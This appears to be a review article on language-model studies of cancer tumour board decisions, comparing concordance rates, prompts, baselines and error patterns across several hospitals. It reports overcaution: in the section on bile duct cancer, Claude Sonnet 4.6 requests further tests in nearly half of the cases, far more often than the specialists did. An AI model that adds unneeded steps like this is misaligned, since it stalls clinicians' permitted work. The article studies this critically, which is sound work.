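*Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions*, from the European Society for Medical Oncology, reports on two studies in which professionals made fewer errors and agreed with each other more with AI support. The reduction in errors is the stronger evidence, provided the correct answers came from people who had not seen the AI's advice. Greater agreement can also result from shared mistakes. Suppose two doctors choose between two treatments, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree in 68% of cases. If both start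 copying a model that is right 75% of the time, they agree in every case but make more mistakes.

Evaluators can detect this by recording the board's decision before and after it sees the model's answer and having outside reviewers judge both decisions. Here is an invented result for 100 cases.

| | Right after seeing the model's answer | Wrong after seeing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 81 | 4 | 85 |
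| Wrong before | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The model helped the board correct six wrong decisions but led it to abandon four correct ones, a net improvement of two cases. If the four new mistakes were more harmful than the six corrected ones, patients would be worse off despite the board making more correct decisions.

A pilot at Oxford could test such effects without risk to patients. *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes TrustedMDT, a system that summarises a patient's records, determines the cancer's stage and drafts a treatment plan. Clinicians can question it during a meeting through Microsoft Teams. *The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) presents a protocol for evaluating it in two phases. The first compares its output with experts' decisions and physicians'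 preferences on anonymous cases. In the second, clinicians use it in simulated board meetings. In its announcement, the university gives no results and says the system needs further evaluation before clinical use.

The simulated meetings can measure whether clinicians find the summaries useful and whether the system supports their discussion. Both matter in Britain, where teams often have less than two minutes per patient and missing information postpones 7% of cases, according to a Cancer Research UK review that the university cites. A tool that found a missing scan report before the meeting could prevent a postponement even if it never changed a treatment.

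The pilot is less independent than an outside test. Oxford University Hospitals lists Andrew Soltan, who led the system's design, as principal investigator for *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of "TrustedMDT-Copilot"*. Microsoft paid for computing and data labelling, according to the University of Oxford's *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*, while a university seed fund supports the evaluation.

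Because no patient's treatment depends on a simulated meeting, the researchers could also insert wrong recommendations into some of the cases. If clinicians rejected most of these but accepted most of the correct ones, they would be using the system with good judgement. If they accepted both equally often, they would still be exposed to the remaining mistakes of even a more accurate model.

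## What tumour-board tests have found

In the tests of 2025 and 2026, language models matched tumour boards in from about a third of cases to more than nine in ten. One of these tests, *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology* (Mergen, Busch and colleagues, 2026), compared Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, with a board in Munich. Another, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026), compared two Google models with a board in Ankara.

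The baselines, for always giving the board's most common answer, and the kappa for Llama 3.3 are calculations from the published counts.

| Study and cancer | Cases | Model | What counts as a match | Concordance | Baseline | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capobianco and colleagues, digestive system | 100 | GPT-5 | Same category (of nine) as any option the board listed | 85% | – | – |
| Jo and colleagues, liver, bile duct and pancreas | 107 | GPT-5.2 | Same first treatment | 68.2% | 72.0% | 0.37 |
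| Mergen and colleagues, pancreas | 42 | Llama 3.3 | Same category (of three) | 78.6% | 54.8% | 0.60 |
| Palzer and colleagues, bile duct | 50 | GPT-5.4 | Same category | 80% | 56% | 0.69 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same category | 56% | 56% | 0.43 |
| Palzer and colleagues, liver cells | 50 | GPT-5.4 | Same category | 66% | 20% | 0.60 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same category | 38% | 20% | 0.31 |
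| Farzaliyeva and colleagues, bowel | 300 | Gemini 2.5 with a guideline | Same category (of six) | 85.0% | 42.0% | 0.79 (weighted) |
| | | MedGemma 27B without one | Same category (of six) | 70.3% | 42.0% | 0.57 (weighted) |
| *Precision oncology meets Generative AI*, stromal tumours | 99 | ChatGPT-5 | Full marks on all five parts of the answer | 52.5% | – | – |
| Dindelegan and colleagues, breast | 86 | GPT-5.5 | Same decision, for five decisions per patient | 85.3% | – | – |
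| Buhr and colleagues, head and neck | 17 | Gemma-3-12b | Same aim, cure or palliation | 94% | – | – |
| | | Gemma-3-12b | Same first-choice treatment | 35% | – | – |
| *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, blood | 555 | HemaGuide | At least 8 of 10 points for drugs, aim and fit to the patient | 81.8% | – | – |

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

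The highest and lowest figures in the table both come from testing Gemma-3-12b on the same 17 patients. It agreed with the Mainz board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases, but named the board's preferred treatment in only six. The other model in that study, gpt-oss-20b, agreed on whether to aim for a cure in only 10 cases but named the preferred treatment in seven, one more than Gemma.

The mix of cases matters as much as the rule. GPT-5.4 scored 66% in liver-cell cancer and 80% in bile duct cancer, but it beat the baseline by 46 points in the first and by 24 in the second. The liver-cell decisions were harder to guess because the Aachen board spread those patients over nine kinds of treatment, with no more than a fifth of them receiving any one kind, while it sent over half of the bile duct patients to surgery.

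Researchers also differ in which patients they leave out. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, a feasibility study in pancreatic cancer, analysed 125 of the 269 patients one hospital's board had discussed, keeping only those with complete information. Its data file does not record why the other 144 were left out, and the researchers warn that the result may be too optimistic if those cases were harder.

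Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patients, published between January 2023 and November 2025. In the 11 studies that covered breast cancer, concordance ranged from 16% to 94%. The reviewers did not calculate an average even for these 11, because the models, prompts and scoring differed too much. Their check of study quality supports that decision, since only eight of the 31 studies hid from the raters which answers came from a model, nine asked the model the same question more than once, and four separated serious disagreements from trivial ones.

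The reviewers see one trend, which they call a "complexity gradient". Models agreed with boards more often on common cancers with detailed guidelines, such as breast and prostate cancer, than on rare ones such as sarcoma. The reviewers caution that this comes from comparing very different studies. The trend could also reflect the boards rather than the models, since the German and Austrian ring trial found that sarcoma boards often disagree with each other.

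### Patients who might still have surgery

Comparisons within a single study are safer, and in several of them the models' failures involved the same kind of decision. Doctors give neoadjuvant treatment before a planned operation, often to shrink the tumour. In pancreatic cancer, this usually means chemotherapy for a tumour that touches major blood vessels. Palliative chemotherapy may use the same drugs, but it aims to prolong life or relieve symptoms, and no operation follows.

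The Munich board had recommended surgery for 12 of 42 newly diagnosed patients, neoadjuvant treatment for seven and palliative treatment for 23. Mergen and colleagues removed these decisions from the notes, along with any mention of treatment already planned or started, and asked Llama 3.3 to choose one of the three categories. They tried four ways of prompting it:

- a plain question;
- a detailed prompt that defined the categories;
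- step-by-step reasoning, repeated seven times, with the most frequent answer counting;
- worked examples, known as few-shot prompting, with four solved cases from each category.

The 12 solved cases could not also serve as test cases, which left 30 patients for the last method.

| Prompt | Surgery | Neoadjuvant | Palliative | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 12/12 | 1/7 | 15/23 | 28/42 (66.7%) |
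| Detailed prompt | 11/12 | 0/7 | 22/23 | 33/42 (78.6%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11/12 | 0/7 | 22/23 | 33/42 (78.6%) |
| Worked examples | 2/8 | 3/3 | 12/19 | 17/30 (56.7%) |

With the two most successful prompts, the model identified none of the seven neoadjuvant patients. Because that group is small, a model that never recommended neoadjuvant treatment but made no other mistake would still score 83%.

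When given worked examples, Llama identified all three remaining neoadjuvant patients, but only by assigning 15 of the 30 patients to that category. Twelve of the 15 assignments were wrong, and the board had sent six of those 12 patients straight to surgery. Llama's overall score was lower than the 63% it would have achieved by answering "palliative" for every patient. Mergen and colleagues call the result for the three neoadjuvant patients statistically unstable.

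Leaving out hard cases can raise a score even when the answers stay the same. The smaller test set excluded four of the seven neoadjuvant patients because they had become worked examples. On the 30 patients who remained, the detailed prompt scored 86.7%, compared with 78.6% on the larger set.

With the detailed prompt, Llama placed five of the seven neoadjuvant patients in the palliative group and two in the surgical group. When a tumour surrounded important vessels but had not clearly spread, it tended to rule out surgery altogether. It also treated uncertain spots on scans as metastases. In one of the five cases classed as palliative, Llama had recommended a firmer diagnosis and better staging, but the test only allowed a choice among three treatments.

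The paper's table of patient characteristics lists liver metastases in three of the seven neoadjuvant patients, but its case descriptions rule out definite distant spread in five. This contradiction makes these errors harder to judge, because a palliative recommendation would be much easier to understand if the notes did report liver metastases.

Llama 3.3 is the oldest general-purpose model in the table, but newer models had similar trouble. The Aachen board chose neoadjuvant drug treatment for six patients with bile duct cancer, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each agreed with the board for only two of them. GPT-5.4 recommended palliative treatment for three of the other four. The Ankara board recommended surgery or another procedure for nine patients with bowel cancer. Gemini 2.5 agreed in three cases and proposed palliative chemotherapy in the other six.

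Together, these three boards recommended an operation, treatment leading to one, or another procedure for 22 patients, and the models recommended palliative treatment for 14 of them. These were the models' worst categories, so the total exaggerates how often such errors occur. GPT-5.4, for example, matched the Aachen board for 24 of the 28 bile duct patients whom the board sent directly to surgery. But models from three companies made this kind of error, across three hospitals, and it could deprive a patient of the chance of a cure.

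The boards may sometimes have been too hopeful about surgery. Aachen surgeons operated on four patients with bile duct cancer for whom GPT-5.4 had advised against immediate surgery or advised getting more information first. They removed the whole tumour in two patients, who had no serious complications and were alive at the last follow-up. In the other two, they found during the operation that they could not remove the tumour, and both patients have since died.

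### Claude's requests for more tests

The Aachen study shows most clearly that two current models can make very different recommendations for the same patients. Palzer and colleagues gave both models the registration forms from 2022 and 2023 and asked for a treatment recommendation. The prompt allowed them to request further tests only if the decision depended on the results. In both cancers, GPT-5.4 matched the board's decisions far more often than the other model did.

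Much of its lead in bile duct cancer came from Claude's caution. Claude asked for more tests before treatment in 22 of 50 cases, GPT-5.4 in five and the board in three. Setting these requests aside changes the comparison:

| Bile duct cancer | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in all cases | 40/50 (80%) | 28/50 (56%) |
| Requests for more tests | 5 | 22 |
| Matches when the model gave a treatment plan | 38/45 (84%) | 25/28 (89%) |

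The last row shows that the 24-point gap is little evidence about Claude's choice of treatment. It does not show that Claude was the better model, because Claude may have recommended a treatment only in the easier cases. In liver-cell cancer, Claude's caution explains less of the gap. It asked for tests in 17 cases and matched the board in 19 of the other 33 (58%), still below GPT-5.4's 66% across all 50.

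Independent experts have not judged whether Claude's requests were sensible. Some may have been, because doctors had not confirmed the diagnosis with a tissue sample in 19 of the 50 bile duct patients. A list of missing tests could help a board prepare for its meeting, but one that covers almost half of the patients, when the specialists want tests for only three, would soon become a nuisance.

Palzer and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the companies train their models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles, while OpenAI relies more on people's ratings of answers. The study did not test this explanation. It also used one continuous chat per model for all the cases and ran each case once, so the difference may instead have arisen because a model that asked for tests early on kept doing so. But the chat probably doesn't fully explain Claude's caution,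 since the same model was also the best at noticing missing facts in the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark.

GPT-5.4 had its own bias, towards local treatment such as destroying the tumour with heat. It recommended local treatment for 17 patients with liver-cell cancer, while the board recommended it for six. The published agreement for local treatment is 100%, because those 17 patients included all six of the board's. The 11 extra recommendations appear only as mismatches under other treatments.

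### Gemini with a guideline, MedGemma without

Farzaliyeva and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 300 patients, but did not give the two models the same information. Gemini 2.5, a general model that runs on Google's servers, received the US National Cancer Institute's treatment guidance for colorectal cancer, about 85,000 tokens long, with every case. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained on medical data and which hospitals can run on their own computers, received only the case because the researchers' hardware could not handle the added guidance.

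Gemini matched the board in 255 cases and MedGemma in 211. Nearly all of that difference comes from one decision.

| Board's decision | Cases | Gemini matches | MedGemma matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active surveillance | 84 | 75 | 33 |
| All other decisions | 216 | 180 | 178 |

Active surveillance here means regular check-ups without further treatment. MedGemma recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of these 84 patients. The two models performed almost equally for all other patients.

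A guideline that explains when patients can safely go without chemotherapy might produce this pattern, as might a general tendency of MedGemma to overtreat. The researchers acknowledge that they compared two set-ups, not just two models. Running Gemini again without the guideline would have distinguished between these explanations and required no new hardware. If its matches on surveillance had dropped towards 33, the guideline would account for most of the difference between the models.

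Two senior members of the board also rated the safety of each answer without knowing which model had produced it. They considered seven of Gemini's 300 recommendations (2.3%) harmful and another 42 potentially risky. For MedGemma, they counted 37 harmful and 76 potentially risky recommendations. A recommendation could differ from the board's decision without being rated harmful, since the raters called 32 of Gemini's recommendations discordant but only seven harmful. But the raters belonged to the board whose decisions served as the reference, so they may have judged departures from those decisions too severely.

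The researchers also ran MedGemma at a temperature of 1 instead of 0. Concordance rose to 73.5%, although the table behind that figure omits two surgical cases. Harmful recommendations rose from 37 to 44, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Supplying past cases to the model

Adding a guideline is one way to give a model more information. HemaGuide, the system for blood cancers from Heidelberg, adds earlier patients too. It first turns a patient's documents into a structured summary and then chooses one of three routes:

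- For a standard case, it follows a flowchart based on guidelines and the hospital's own procedures.
- For an advanced case, it searches its memory of earlier board discussions for similar patients and adds recent literature.
- For a case with genetic findings, it assesses how likely each mutation is to drive the cancer and looks for matching studies.

The system finds similar patients by converting sections of each record, such as the diagnosis and treatment history, into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a patient can match an earlier one on treatment history even if their exact diagnoses differ.

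The developers tested six language models on 45 difficult cases, once alone and once inside HemaGuide. Blinded haematologists rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as agreement with the board and attention to the individual patient. The open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 3.21 alone and 4.22 inside HemaGuide. Four blinded residents (doctors in specialist training) also judged answers to 15 cases from each of three groups of blood cancer. Out of 15 answers per group, they accepted a median of 3.5 to 7.5 from the plain model and 11.5 to 12.75 from HemaGuide.

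Another experiment tested which components of the system mattered. It used 15 cases, five for each route, and counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 8 out of 10. The plain model got none right, and the full system got 13. With flowcharts alone, the model got all five standard cases right but only one advanced case. With past cases, literature and an expanded patient summary together, it got four advanced cases right. The researchers report that no single component was enough for every type of case, so past cases contributed to the improvement but do not account for all of it. With five cases per type, a single case changes a result by 20 percentage points.

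The plain model's score of zero probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. In the residents' comparison, a plain model got between a quarter and half of the cases right, though on a different scale and with different patients.

To check whether HemaGuide works outside its own hospital in Heidelberg, the developers ran it without adjustment on 555 cases from a university hospital in Munich, and it matched the Munich board in 81.8% of them. In Heidelberg, they ran it for a month on cases the board was about to discuss, without showing anyone its answers, and it matched the board in 53 of 64 (82.8%). These similar results are good evidence that HemaGuide does not depend heavily on Heidelberg's preferences, although both hospitals are large German centres with access to the same drugs.

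The evidence is weaker on how well HemaGuide would perform on the full range of cases a board sees. The developers describe the Heidelberg cases as unselected, but they excluded 28 of the original 92. In Munich they excluded 150 of 705, including 87 with missing diagnostic information. They tested only HemaGuide on these cases, so the results do not show how much better it did than a plain model would have.

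In about half of its disagreements with the boards, HemaGuide recommended a different drug regimen that guidelines also support. Reviewers found invented facts or drugs in two of 664 cases.

A small simulation suggests that HemaGuide might help residents. They matched the board in about 60% of 30 complex cases when working alone, and came close to senior physicians when using the system. Only four residents and three senior physicians took part, and the researchers did not test whether HemaGuide helps senior physicians.

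### GPT-5 on exam questions and on patients

*Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* (Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on both an exam and real patient cases. The exam was the American College of Radiology's 2021 test for trainee radiation oncologists, which has 300 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 averaged 92.8% over five runs. GPT-4 had scored 78.8% and GPT-3.5 62.1%.

The researchers then wrote short case descriptions (vignettes) of 60 patients treated in 2025 and asked GPT-5 for a treatment plan with a two-line summary for each. Four senior radiation oncologists rated the summaries from 1 (not clinically justifiable) to 4 (fully correct). The average correctness rating was 3.24. The average was 3 or higher in 41 cases and between 2 and 3 in 14. The remaining five plans contained major errors, three in the radiotherapy and two in the drug treatment.

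An average rating of 3.24 cannot be converted fairly into an exam mark. It is 81% of the maximum but only 75% of the way from the lowest rating to the highest, and 68% of the plans averaged at least 3. On exam questions, GPT-5 got 47 of 49 right about treatment decisions and scored around 90% on digestive cancers. But its weakest plans were for rectal and anal cancers, averaging 2.75 for radiotherapy before rectal surgery and 2.33 for tumours that had come back. For one patient with rectal cancer, GPT-5 left out the test for microsatellite instability, a sign of the same repair defect that the woman's board wanted to rule out before treating her. Exam questions cannot reveal that kind of omission because they give the relevant facts and list the possible answers.

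The ratings are weak evidence because the four specialists agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.08 for correctness) and each subgroup contained only a few patients. The specialists also judged the plans on their merits rather than against a board's decision.

Some vignettes made the task easier than it would be before a board meeting because they included the board's recommendation, as both examples printed in the article do. In one, the board had recommended total neoadjuvant therapy for an 83-year-old woman with rectal cancer, and GPT-5 then proposed the same treatment. Since the board had already made the main choice, the specialists were rating how well GPT-5 filled in the drugs and doses. The exam may also have been too easy, because questions from 2021 could have been in GPT-5's training data.

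### Older and newer models

Each of these results describes a particular model at a particular time. Most of the studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed used OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1. More recent tests go up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March 2026, and GPT-5.5, which the Cluj researchers tested in July. BEACON includes newer models but has not published results. Llama 3.3's failure to find neoadjuvant patients is therefore no evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 would also miss them.

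A newer model does not necessarily agree with boards more often. Konzmann and colleagues cite a breast cancer study in which agreement improved considerably from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o tied in Tübingen, and at Bundang GPT-5.2 matched the board in five fewer cases than GPT-4o on first answers. The Tübingen and Bundang comparisons each used the same patients for the old and new models, which makes them more informative than any comparison across studies. Dinç and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4 on the exam, but they did not give GPT-4 the 60 vignettes, so their study cannot show whether treatment plans also improved.
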